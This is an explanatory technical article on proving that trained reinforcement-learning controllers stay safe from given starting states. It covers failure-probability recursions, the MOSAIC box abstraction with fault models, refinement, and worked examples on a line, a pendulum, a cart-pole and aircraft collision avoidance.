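# Regions of Guaranteed Safe Behaviour for a Trained Agent

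## What a safe region of starting states is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to control something such as a robot, a vehicle or a heating system by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network that takes in measurements and outputs an action. Such networks can control difficult systems well, but they are large and opaque, and even many successful test runs do not rule out failure from a situation nobody tried. Verification tries to prove, after training, that the agent will avoid failure, or will avoid it with at least a stated probability.

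A proof of this sort usually depends on where the agent starts. A controller that balances a pole can recover from a slight tilt but not from a steep one, so it often makes little sense to call the whole agent "safe" or "unsafe". Researchers instead look for the set of starting states from which the probability of failure stays below a chosen limit. They need a limit because, in a system with randomness, each starting state has its own probability of failure rather than a certain outcome. The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In 2008 Abate, Prandini and colleagues defined such sets for systems that mix continuous motion with random switching, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, and tested them on a controller that heats one room of a building at a time.

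### The definitions

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) sets up the problem for neural network controllers. A *state* is the list of numbers that describes the agent and its surroundings at one moment. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, a standard benchmark, the four numbers are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *policy* is the trained rule that picks an action in each state. In this setting it has no memory or randomness, so the same state always produces the same action.

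An *environment model* gives the state one time step later if the chosen action is executed correctly. Bacci and Parker assume this model is known and deterministic. Randomness comes from a *fault model*, which describes how often and in what way the hardware executes a chosen action incorrectly. Their main example is the "sticky" action, which has a fixed probability of executing twice in one time step. The policy, environment model and fault model together determine P(s, s′), the probability that the agent moves from state s to state s′ in one time step.

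It remains to say what counts as failing, and by when. The *failure set* contains the states that count as unsafe, such as those with the pole tilted past recovery. The *horizon* k is the number of time steps over which the agent must stay out of that set. Write F(s, k) for the probability that an agent starting in s enters the failure set within k steps. It obeys a recursion:

- F(s, k) = 1 if s is already in the failure set.
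- F(s, 0) = 0 if s is outside the failure set.
- Otherwise F(s, k) is the sum of P(s, s′) × F(s′, k − 1) over every state s′ that can follow s.

The last line holds because, to fail within k steps, an agent that has not failed yet must first move to a next state and then fail within the remaining k − 1 steps. F(s, k) never decreases as k grows, since a longer run only adds opportunities to fail.

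Given a *threshold* p, the safe set of starting states, or *true region*, contains every possible start s with F(s, k) < p. For any set of starts, the worst failure probability is the supremum of F(s, k) over the set, meaning the smallest number that no state's failure probability exceeds. We use a supremum instead of a maximum because the failure probabilities of infinitely many states can approach a worst value without any of them reaching it. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) defines the safety of a set of starts as the infimum, or largest lower bound, of the probability of staying safe, which equals one minus the supremum of the failure probability.

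Each safe region belongs to one given policy. Abate and colleagues also define a larger set, which contains every starting state from which *some* policy would be safe enough. The trained agent may still not be safe enough when it starts from a state in that set.

### A point on a line

A small example that can be solved by hand illustrates these definitions. A point x starts between −3 and 3, and the agent can move it 2 to the left or 2 to the right. The agent's policy is to move the point left if x is 0 or more, and right otherwise. With probability 0.2 the action executes twice, so the point travels 4 instead of 2. The agent fails if a step ends with |x| above 3.

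From a start at 0.5, the policy moves left and the point normally lands at −1.5. If the action sticks, the point lands at −3.5 and the agent has failed. A sticking action causes failure from every start with |x| below 1 (the inner states), so their one-step failure probability is 0.2. From a start at 2.5, the point lands at 0.5, or at −1.5 if the action sticks, and neither is a failure. Every start with |x| strictly between 1 and 3 (the outer states) has a one-step failure probability of 0.

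For longer horizons only the traffic between the two groups matters. An inner point that survives always lands among the outer states. An outer point lands among the inner states with probability 0.8 and among the outer ones with probability 0.2. The recursion then gives, for two steps:

- inner: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2
- outer: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16

And for three:

- inner: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.328
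- outer: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.192

Four starting points, −3, −1, 1 and 3, fall outside both groups. From 1 the point goes to −1 or, if the action sticks, to −3, which is on the edge but not over it. From 3 it goes to 1 or −1. The moves from −1 and −3 are the same with the signs reversed. These four points lead only to one another, so the agent never fails from any of them.

| Starting state | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
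|---|---|---|---|
| Inner: less than 1 from the centre | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.328 |
| Outer: strictly between 1 and 3 from the centre | 0 | 0.16 | 0.192 |
| Exactly 1 or 3 from the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.18 and a horizon of one or two steps, the true region contains all states from 1 to 3 and from −3 to −1. At three steps, the states strictly inside those intervals reach 0.192, which is above the threshold, so only the four points ±1 and ±3 remain. The extra step shrinks the region from two thirds of the line to zero length, so a region stated without its horizon is close to meaningless.

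The hole is also oddly placed, because the centre is the most dangerous place to start even though it is as far as possible from both edges. A doubled move covers 4 units. An agent starting at 2.5 has room for that toward the far edge, but one starting at 0 doesn't have room in either direction.

Bacci and Parker require the failure probability to be strictly below the threshold, whereas Abate and colleagues let it equal the threshold. In the example, with a threshold of exactly 0.2 and two steps, the inner states, which make up a third of the line, are unsafe under the strict rule but safe under the other. The strict rule applies from here on.

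The four points form what Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, call a robust invariant set. A system that starts in such a set stays in it, whatever the random disturbance. From every other start on the line, the agent eventually fails. Its probability of failing during any two steps is at least 0.16, so its chance of surviving 2n steps is at most 0.84 to the power n, which approaches zero as n grows.

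### Why a sound method returns a subset

A method is *sound* if every state it classifies as safe is safe under the assumed model. The *certified region* is the set of states that a sound method has shown to be safe, so it lies within the true region. The two regions were equal on the line, but the certified region can be smaller.

With a sticky action, each state has at most two successors, so a run of k steps from a single start can unfold in at most 2^k ways, and for a short horizon a computer can add them all up. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many starts, and outside toy examples they do not divide neatly into two groups. With continuous noise, even a single start becomes hard. Laurenti and Lahijanian observe that the exact safety probability is generally intractable, including for simple linear systems.

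So a method computes an upper bound U(s) on F(s, k), which is easier than computing F(s, k) itself, and certifies the states where U(s) is below the threshold p. These states belong to the true region because F(s, k) ≤ U(s) < p. If U(s) is at or above p, the state may be unsafe, or it may be safe but the bound too loose to show it.

Suppose a crude method assigns each start on the line the highest failure probability of any start within 0.5 of it. At two steps and a threshold of 0.18, the states between 1 and 1.5 from the centre take the value 0.2 from their inner neighbours, so the method rejects them. It certifies only the states from 1.5 to 3 on either side. These are all safe, but they cover only three quarters of the true region by length. At three steps the method certifies nothing, because each of the four safe points has unsafe neighbours.

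Leaving safe states out of the certified region has practical as well as theoretical drawbacks. In *From Global to Local*, a paper on drone racing, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) switch to a slower fallback controller whenever the drone is outside the certified region. They therefore run a second round of checks in flight, near the region's edge, to recover some of the states that the first round left out.

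### One state's risk, the share of bad states, and confidence

Safety papers often make claims that hold "with probability at least 99 per cent", but the percentage can refer to different things. The failure probability F(s, k) applies to a single starting state, s. For example, if the point is started at 0.5 a thousand times and runs for two steps each time, about 200 of the runs will fail.

The share of starting states that are unsafe depends on how the starting states are chosen. If every position between −3 and 3 is equally likely, one third of starts are unsafe at two steps and a threshold of 0.18. At three steps the share is 100 per cent, even though four perfectly safe points exist. The share also doesn't measure how likely the unsafe starts are to fail. At two steps, it would still be one third if every inner start failed with certainty.

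Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, aim to bound the probability that a whole run stays safe when the starting state is drawn at random, so their bound averages over starting states. On the line, the corresponding chance of failure within two steps is 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.16, or about 0.173. The agent therefore meets the limit of 0.18 on average, even though a third of its starting states break it. This average is a reasonable target if the agent really will start at random from that distribution, but it doesn't justify starting the agent at the centre.

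*Confidence* comes in when a method relies on a random sample, and it concerns the sample. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, draw N starting states at random, verify each one separately, and count the number V that pass. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, the true share of safe starts is at least

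V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ).

The same formula applies to the line at two steps, where the recursion determines exactly whether each sampled start is safe. If 667 of 1,000 sampled starts pass, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) that at least 62.4 per cent of all starts are safe. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the same sample supports only 60.5 per cent. The bound drops because of the stricter confidence level, not because of any change in the agent. The inner states still fail at 0.2, and the true share of safe starts is still two thirds.

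The word "sound" also has a second meaning, which applies to results that hold with a stated confidence. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) defines a sampling procedure as sound if, over many repetitions, its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, typically 95 per cent. At that level, up to one in twenty of a sound procedure's intervals may be wrong. A method that is sound in the strict sense never errs in this way, provided its model is right.

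Many guarantees combine several of these quantities, and the order of nesting matters. Wu and colleagues seek a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled disturbances, every x in the certified set has probability at least 1 − ε that a run from it stays safe forever. The outer probability, 1 − δ, is the confidence. Smith and colleagues have a similar outer layer, but inside it they bound the probability that a randomly drawn start is unsafe and their certificate calls it safe.

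If ε is 0.01 in both guarantees, the first allows every certified start to fail in up to one run in a hundred. The second allows up to one per cent of the random draws to be unsafe starts labelled safe, and because the drone's model contains no randomness, such a start fails every time. Because of this possible one per cent error, the subset property from the previous section does not strictly hold for Smith and colleagues' region, although they call it a conservative under-approximation.

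### One action or a whole run

Much work on neural network policies addresses the narrower question of whether the policy chooses a bad action in a given state. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the property to prove is that the network never selects "forward" there for any sensor noise within some limit. The proof needs no model of the environment, so general-purpose tools for neural networks can handle it. Step-wise verification is the most mature part of the field. Multi-step verification checks whether any run from a given set of starting states ends in a collision. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long horizon, because small errors compound.

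*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses a very strict test for single actions, labelling an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. It calls a policy safe if the policy picks a safe action in every state where an unsafe one exists. If a policy passes this test everywhere, every run that starts in a safe state stays safe. That guarantee no longer follows if the policy passes in only some states, or if the test tolerates a small risk.

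The line is an example of the first problem. From an outer state such as 2.5, moving left is safe by this strict label and moving right is certain to fail. The policy moves left. With probability 0.8, that move takes the point to an inner state, where neither action is safe because a doubled move in either direction overshoots. Every outer state passes the single-action test with a one-step failure probability of zero, but has a failure probability of 0.192 over three steps. With only these two actions, no other policy would do better from any start.

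If the test allows a failure risk of at most q in every state, the agent survives each step with probability at least 1 − q, so it fails within k steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − q)^k. For the line, with q = 0.2 and three steps, this gives 0.488, against true values of 0.328 and 0.192. The bound is valid but loose, and it cannot identify a safe region because it is the same for every starting state. To identify one, a method has to follow the runs from each part of the state space separately.

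## Covering every starting state with boxes

One way to follow the runs from every part of the state space is to divide the possible starting states into boxes and follow each box as a whole. A box gives every variable a lower and an upper limit, so it is an interval in one dimension and a rectangle in two. A finite number of boxes can cover the infinitely many starting states. If each box has a valid upper bound on the failure probability of every state inside it, the bounds together cover every starting state.

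Simulation cannot prove that an agent is safe from every starting state. Suppose an agent can start anywhere between 0 and 3, and the only unsafe starts lie in a strip 0.001 wide. A thousand random starts have about a 72 per cent chance of all missing the strip. If the agent fails from the strip with probability 0.2, even a run that starts there will probably end safely. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, study networks that steer aircraft away from collisions and reject simulation as proof for the same reason.

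In 2020 Bacci and Parker applied the idea to neural network policies running on faulty hardware, with a method called MOSAIC (MOdel SAfe Intelligent Control). Researchers had built finite models of continuous random systems before, but that work did not deal with policies encoded as neural networks, as Bacci and Parker (2022) point out in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

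Katz and colleagues note that earlier methods for neural network controllers typically reported only whether the system could reach an unsafe state, so a single very unlikely path to failure was enough to judge a system unsafe. On the line from the previous section, with a horizon of two steps, such a method would reject every start except the four points ±1 and ±3. A method that uses probabilities with a threshold of 0.18 would accept two thirds of the line as safe.

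### Faults as lists of actions

In MOSAIC, a fault replaces the chosen action with a list of actions. For each action a, the fault model f(a) contains the lists that the hardware may execute when the policy picks a, together with their probabilities. Bacci and Parker give two examples:

- A skipped action: the empty list with probability p, and a alone with probability 1 − p.
- A sticky action: the list "a, a" with probability p, and a alone with probability 1 − p.

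The format can also represent other faults. For example, if a motor sometimes turns the wrong way, one of its lists is the opposite action.

Write E(s, a) for the state that follows s when action a works correctly, and E(s, w) for the state after the hardware has executed a whole list w. An empty list leaves s as it is, and a longer list applies E once for each item. If π(s) is the action that the policy picks in s, the probability of moving from s to s′ in one time step is

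P(s, s′) = the sum of f(π(s))(w) over all lists w with E(s, w) = s′.

The sum is needed because two different lists can lead to the same state. For a sticky action, the agent moves to E(s, a) with probability 1 − p and to E(E(s, a), a) with probability p. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the agent got there, so the system is a *Markov process*.

These definitions are physically odd. E describes a full time step of motion, so an action that executes twice moves a falling pole through two time steps, while a skipped action freezes the pole in mid-air until the next step. A real pole keeps falling when its motor does nothing. Modelling this would require adding a "no push" action to the list of possible actions and having the fault substitute it for the chosen one.

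### Finding where the network picks each action

MOSAIC calls each box an *abstract state*, because it treats a whole set of states as one. To compute where the states in a box go next, it must first determine which actions the policy picks there. Evaluating the network at a few points isn't enough, because the action could change between them.

The network scores each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest score. To find where the policy picks an action a, MOSAIC adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the policy picks a and positive where it doesn't. MOSAIC then computes a lower and an upper bound on this output over the box. If the upper bound is below zero, the policy picks a in every state of the box. If the lower bound is above zero, it never picks a there. If zero lies between the bounds, MOSAIC cuts the box in half across its longest side and repeats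 the test on both halves.

This procedure adapts *branch and bound*, a standard way to find the lowest value of a function by splitting its domain and bounding the function on each piece. The usual version discards every piece that cannot contain the lowest value. MOSAIC keeps all the pieces because it needs a complete map of the actions.

The bounds themselves come from following ranges of numbers through the network. Bacci and Parker's networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Over a given box, the input x of a unit ranges between some l and some u. If both have the same sign, the unit behaves as a simple linear function. If l is negative and u is positive, MOSAIC only requires the output y to lie in a triangle:

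y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.5 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. Errors like this feed into the next layer and can make the final bounds too wide to show whether the box is safe. Halving an undecided box usually helps because each unit's input then has a narrower range, so more units stay on one side of zero and the remaining triangles shrink.

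Splitting cannot settle every box, though. The border between two actions usually runs diagonally across the variables, and no finite set of boxes matches a diagonal exactly, so a thin layer of boxes along the border always stays undecided. Bacci and Parker stop splitting at a chosen precision and don't spell out what MOSAIC then does with the undecided boxes. To remain sound, the model must include every action that is still possible in such a box. Katz and colleagues do this. If the network could output several actions somewhere in a cell, they assume that any point in the cell could produce any of them.

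### Moving a box forward

Once MOSAIC has a sub-box in which the policy always picks the same action, it computes where that action takes the sub-box, once for each list in the fault model. It uses *interval arithmetic*, which applies ordinary operations to ranges instead of single numbers. On the line, moving left by 2 turns the interval [1.5, 3] into [−0.5, 1]. The result must contain every state the agent could reach, but it may also contain states the agent cannot reach.

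Some of this excess arises because interval arithmetic treats repeated appearances of a variable as if they were unrelated. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x² lies between 0 and 0.25. Interval arithmetic finds that x and x² each range from 0 to 1, then subtracts one range from the other to get −1 to 1.

The shape of the boxes also adds states that the agent can't reach. For example, a pendulum might start with an angle between 0 and 0.1 radians and an angular velocity between −1 and 1 radians per second, then swing for 0.05 seconds at constant velocity. The new angle lies between −0.05 and 0.15 radians. States with a high velocity end up at larger angles than states with a low one, so they fill a slanted strip with the same area as the original rectangle. The smallest box around this strip has twice that area. At the next time step, MOSAIC starts from the whole box, including two corners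 that the pendulum never visits, and then adds a new margin. Bacci (2021) calls this build-up the wrapping effect in his doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

If any part of the new box touches the failure set, MOSAIC counts the whole box as failed and stops tracking it. Otherwise, MOSAIC adds the box to the list to process at the next time step, and repeats this until the horizon ends.

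### A model with choices

The boxes and the moves between them form a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model in which each step consists of a choice followed by a random outcome with known probabilities. The choices in an MDP are normally the actions open to an agent, but here the agent's policy is fixed and the choices stand for the sub-boxes. The model records which box the agent is in but not where in the box it is, so any of the sub-boxes, and therefore any of their actions, could apply.

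In the line example, the policy moves left throughout the box from 1.5 to 3, so this box has only one choice. With a horizon of two steps and the same sticking probability of 0.2, that choice leads to the box from −0.5 to 1 with probability 0.8 and to the box from −2.5 to −1 with probability 0.2.

The box from −0.5 to 1 contains 0, where the policy changes direction, so the agent can move either way from this box. From states below 0 it moves right, and a sticking action takes it to between 3.5 and 4, which is a failure. From states between 0 and 1 it moves left, and a sticking action takes it to between −4 and −3, which also touches the failure set. The one-step bound is therefore 0.2 for either direction. From the box between −2.5 and −1, the agent moves right and cannot fail in one step. For the original box this gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16, the same value that the exact recursion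 gave for these starts.

In general, write M(b, k) for the highest probability of failing within k steps from box b, over all ways of making the choices. Let b₁, b₂ and so on be the sub-boxes of b, let aⱼ be the action that the policy picks in bⱼ, and let Ê(bⱼ, w) be the box that interval arithmetic returns for bⱼ and the list w. Then:

- M(b, k) = 1 if b contains any failure state.
- M(b, 0) = 0 if b contains none.
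- Otherwise M(b, k) is the largest value, over all sub-boxes bⱼ, of the sum of f(aⱼ)(w) × M(Ê(bⱼ, w), k − 1) over all lists w.

Bacci and Parker use PRISM, an existing program for analysing probabilistic models, for this calculation. Taking the largest value means assuming that the agent is always in the worst sub-box. This is pessimistic, because there may be no single starting state that leads the agent through the worst sub-boxes of two consecutive steps.

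### Why the maximum is an upper bound

The guarantee depends on one theorem: if a state s lies in a box b, then F(s, k) ≤ M(b, k), where F(s, k) is the true failure probability under the assumed model. Bacci and Parker prove this by induction on k. Their argument, slightly shortened, is as follows.

When k = 0 and s is a failure state, b contains a failure state, so F(s, 0) and M(b, 0) both equal 1. If s is not a failure state, F(s, 0) is 0 and M(b, 0) cannot be lower.

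Now suppose the theorem holds for k − 1 steps, for every state and every box that contains it. If b contains a failure state, then M(b, k) = 1 and there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise s itself is not a failure state, and it lies in one of the sub-boxes, say bⱼ. The policy picks aⱼ in s, so

F(s, k) = the sum of f(aⱼ)(w) × F(E(s, w), k − 1) over all lists w.

The box Ê(bⱼ, w) contains every state the agent can reach from bⱼ by executing w, so it contains E(s, w). By the assumption for k − 1 steps, F(E(s, w), k − 1) is at most M(Ê(bⱼ, w), k − 1). Substituting this upper bound into each term of the sum gives the value of choice j in the MDP, which is at most M(b, k) because M(b, k) is the largest value over all choices. So F(s, k) ≤ M(b, k), which completes the proof.

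MOSAIC can therefore certify every starting box whose M(b, k) is below the threshold. The largest M(b, k) over a set of boxes also bounds the failure probability from any start in that set.

The proof doesn't depend on the size of the boxes, so the bound is still correct when they are large, though it may be useless. It is therefore safe to start with a coarse cover and refine it later. The proof does require each successor box to contain every real successor, so MOSAIC only works with environment models whose formulas interval arithmetic can handle.

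### Splitting the starting boxes

After the first pass, some starting boxes have a bound at or above the threshold. MOSAIC splits these boxes, rebuilds the part of the MDP that begins in them, and solves it again. Bacci and Parker call this *refinement*. It continues until no unsafe box remains or the boxes reach a minimum size. Splitting the starting boxes also makes the later steps more precise, because smaller boxes have smaller successors.

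On the part of the line from 0 to 3, with a horizon of one step and a threshold of 0.18, the true region runs from 1 to 3. The policy moves left from every one of these starts, and only a sticking action can cause a failure. A box therefore gets a bound of 0.2 if it contains any point below 1, and a bound of 0 if it does not. The first box covers the whole interval, so MOSAIC certifies nothing. Halving every unsafe box, again and again, gives the following:

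| Rounds of halving | Certified starts | Share of the interval | Boxes still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 1.125 to 3 | 62.5% | 3 |
| 4 | 1.125 to 3 | 62.5% | 6 |
| 5 | 1.03125 to 3 | 65.6% | 11 |

The true share is 66.7 per cent. Halving never reaches it exactly, because the boundary lies a third of the way along the interval and the cuts fall only at halves, quarters, eighths and so on. But after n rounds, the missing part is smaller than one box, whose width is 1/2ⁿ of the interval.

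The second round gains nothing because it splits the box from 0 to 1.5 at 0.75, which leaves unsafe starts on both sides. A cut at 1 would have found the whole true region at once. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (2021), which also splits cells to tighten safety bounds, contains a general result of this sort. When a flat cut divides a cell in two, at least one of the new cells keeps the old bound on the probability of moving to a given neighbour, because it contains some of the old cell's worst points. The other cell's bound can improve if all the worst points lie on one side of the cut, and the paper's method lowers that bound by moving the cut away from them. MOSAIC doesn't optimise where it cuts, and Bacci and Parker later described its refinement as "more basic" than the one in their 2022 paper, which deals with policies that choose actions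 at random.

Most of the later splitting on the line is wasted. After five rounds, ten of the eleven unsafe boxes lie entirely below 1, where every start fails with probability 0.2. Splitting these boxes further cannot certify them, but MOSAIC computes only upper bounds on the failure probability, so it cannot distinguish them from boxes that further splitting would certify. Bacci and Parker suggest adding lower bounds in future work.

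Analysing the network takes a lot of computation, and boxes from different runs often overlap, so MOSAIC stores the areas it has already analysed in an R\*-tree, an index for finding rectangles quickly. When a new box overlaps an old one, MOSAIC only has to analyse the part that the old one doesn't cover.

### The pendulum and the cart-pole

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control problems. In the pendulum problem, a motor at one end of a pole has to hold the pole upright, but it is too weak to bring the pole back once it has tilted too far. The state is the pole's angle and angular velocity. The cart-pole problem is the one from the previous section. Its state has four variables, and the agent can push the cart left or right.

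They trained the controllers themselves so that training would account for the faults. Each network has three layers of 64 units, followed by an output for each action. Training used Deep Q-network, an algorithm that teaches a network to predict the long-run reward of each action, and ran for 6,000 attempts of at most 1,000 steps each. Every action had a 0.2 probability of executing twice, and the horizon was seven steps.

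| | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the state | 2 | 4 |
| Abstract states, first model | up to about 160,000 | up to about 75,000 |
| Abstract states after 50 refinements | about 225,000 | not reported |
| Time on a four-core computer | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

For the pendulum, Bacci and Parker plot the bounds on failure probability as a heatmap, with angle on one axis, angular velocity on the other, and a colour for the bound in each box. They do not fix a threshold, so readers can apply their own. A large area on the right has a bound of exactly zero, so from those starts the pendulum stays up for seven steps even if every action sticks. After 50 refinements, the bounds are lower in many places and new safe areas appear.

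The border between the safe and unsafe areas slopes across the map. Bacci attributes the slope to the controller, which tends to push left and keep the pole tilted slightly to the right. The safe angles depend on the angular velocity, and the two directions of tilt are not equally safe, even though nothing in the task description favours one side. A rule such as "safe if the tilt is below some fixed angle" would have missed both effects.

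A flat map cannot show the four variables of the cart-pole, so Bacci and Parker use two other plots. One is a histogram with the failure bound on the horizontal axis. The height of each bar is the total volume of the starting boxes with that bound. For any threshold, the certified volume is the sum of the bars to its left. Most of the volume has a bound near zero, and Bacci reports a few outliers with bounds of up to 0.33. At any threshold above 0.33, MOSAIC would certify the entire starting set.

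The other plot reduces the four dimensions to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. It draws each box as a bubble whose size represents the box's volume. Large bubbles with bounds near zero dominate the plot. Each axis mixes all four variables, so the plot doesn't show whether a particular tilt is safe.

Seven steps is a short time, though Bacci and Parker do not give the length of a time step in these experiments. The usual cart-pole code advances by 0.02 seconds per step, so seven steps would last 0.14 seconds. Bacci uses the same value, along with 0.001, in a different cart-pole experiment in his thesis. For the pendulum, a simulation by Google (2020) uses steps of 0.05 seconds, so seven steps would last 0.35 seconds.

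The standard cart-pole task runs for up to 500 steps, according to the benchmark's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*. All four variables start between −0.05 and 0.05, and the agent fails if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. With the benchmark's usual masses and forces, a controller that always pushed the same way would need eight steps of motion to tip the pole past 12 degrees, even from the least favourable of these starts. So without faults, no controller could fail within seven steps. With faults, the same controller would fail within seven steps from that start if at least one action stuck, which has a probability of 0.79.

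Bacci and Parker don't say whether they used the default starting states. If they did, bounds near zero are evidence that their controller can handle some doubled pushes at the beginning of a run, but not that it can balance a pole for ten seconds.

### Why the horizon stops at seven

Bacci reports that every horizon longer than seven steps timed out on the pendulum, because the number of boxes grows exponentially. With a sticky action, each sub-box has two successors. If the policy picked a single action throughout every box, one starting box would lead to 2⁷ = 128 boxes at the seventh step. If every box had to be divided into two sub-boxes, there would be 4⁷ = 16,384. Overlaps between boxes save some work, but the number of remaining boxes still multiplies with each step.

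In a forward search, the number of abstract states depends mainly on how many starting boxes there are and how often the policy's borders cut through later boxes. The number of variables matters less directly. The cart-pole has twice as many variables as the pendulum, but its model has fewer than half as many abstract states.

Listing states individually is impractical. Bacci compared MOSAIC with a search that enumerates every state to three decimal places, and stopped the comparison at six steps because the enumeration took more than five hours for longer horizons. A square of starting states with sides of 0.1 contains about 10,000 such states, and a four-dimensional box with the same sides contains about 100 million. Even a complete list at this precision would leave the states between the listed ones unexamined.

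### Reusing a fixed set of cells

Katz and colleagues reached a horizon of 40 steps with a different arrangement of boxes. Their networks advise a pilot once a second whether to climb, descend or carry on, to prevent another aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The state consists of the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are horizontally close, and the previous advice. In their model the pilot reacts one second late, and after any advice other than "clear of conflict" the aircraft accelerates in the wrong direction 20 per cent of the time.

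MOSAIC creates new boxes at every step. Katz and colleagues instead divide the whole state space into cells and use the same cells at every step. When an action takes a cell to a region that overlaps several others, they assign the full probability of that outcome to the worst of them. This keeps the number of cells fixed, but the estimate becomes more pessimistic with each step.

They limit this pessimism by splitting cells where it does the most harm. Before the main calculation, they divide the cells along the borders between the network's actions. They first evaluate the network at the corners of a cell. If the actions there differ, they split the cell immediately and skip the slower analysis that would also show it contains more than one action. For the full problem this took about 656 seconds, compared with an estimated 16,000 for cells of uniform size. During the main calculation they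 also split any cell whose possible next cells have very different failure bounds.

A simplified test measured the effect of each level of splitting, with the other aircraft always descending at 90 feet per second. The last column of the table gives the highest bound across all starts 40 seconds before the aircraft are close.

| Splits a cell if the bounds of its next cells differ by more than | Cells | Time in seconds | Highest bound |
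|---|---|---|---|
| no such splitting | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, with extra splits where actions differ in risk | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

The controller is the same in every row. With 690,000 cells the highest bound is 1.0, which holds for any controller, and with 8.9 million it is about 3 per cent. A high bound from a coarse cover is therefore not evidence that the agent is dangerous. Using the smallest cell size everywhere would have taken 236 million cells.

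The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. The highest bound for any start at 40 seconds was 0.0605, so for any threshold above that, the certified region contains every start in the model. In the worst cell, both aircraft are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. Katz and colleagues also simulated 1,000 flights from various starting points. Risk was high in the same cells in the simulations as in the bounds, although the bounds gave a slightly larger high-risk area, as expected from a method that overestimates. Early in the project, the exhaustive search also exposed an error in how the team had generated the policy, which they say would have been easy to overlook.

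In the worst case, the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of network inputs. Katz and colleagues recommend their method for controllers that take in a few physical quantities, such as speeds and distances, and say it will not scale to controllers that work from camera images.

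## Covering the starting states of a policy that acts at random

MOSAIC cuts every box into sub-boxes in which the policy always picks the same action. That doesn't work for a policy that acts at random, where the network outputs a probability for each action and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. Proximal policy optimisation, a common training algorithm, produces such policies. Bacci gives several reasons for using them, including that opponents find a random agent harder to predict and that randomness can help when two different situations look the same to the agent's sensors.

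The line from the earlier sections shows the difficulty. Suppose the hardware now works perfectly, so every action moves the point by exactly 2. The network gives the action "left" a score of 3x and the action "right" a score of x. A function called *softmax* turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

probability of left = e³ˣ / (e³ˣ + eˣ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ).

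From a start just above 1, the agent moves right with probability 0.119 and goes over the edge. From a start at 2, the probability of moving right is 0.018. An ordinary MDP needs a single probability for each transition, but this one changes continuously between the two starts, so no finite set of sub-boxes makes it constant within each box.

Analysing the agent as if it always took its most probable action gives a result for a different agent. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes an earlier tool that uses this simplification. On the line, the simplified agent would move left from every start between 1 and 2 and would never fail on the first step, while the real one fails up to 12 per cent of the time.

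Bacci and Parker (2022) replace the single numbers with ranges. An *interval MDP* is an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. For each sub-box and action, the model stores lower and upper limits on the probability that the policy picks that action in any state of the sub-box. This method leaves out hardware faults, so the policy is the only source of randomness.

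Interval MDPs were already a standard tool for systems with random noise. Some older methods used ordinary MDPs, calculated the simplification error separately and added it at the end. According to *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), this made their guarantees more conservative than those from interval MDPs.

### Rectangles, octagons and other templates

Bacci and Parker also allow abstract states that are not boxes. They fix a list of directions, called a *template*, and describe each abstract state by how far it extends in each direction. Directions along the axes give boxes. Adding the sums and differences of pairs of variables gives octagons, which are boxes whose corners can be cut off diagonally. A custom template allows sides of any slope.

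The slopes of a template's sides can matter more than their number. In the previous section, a pendulum's starting rectangle became a slanted strip, and the smallest box around the strip had twice the strip's area. An octagon with 45-degree diagonals removes only 2.5 per cent of that box, because the strip slopes by 0.05 radians for each radian per second. A template that includes this slope fits the strip exactly.

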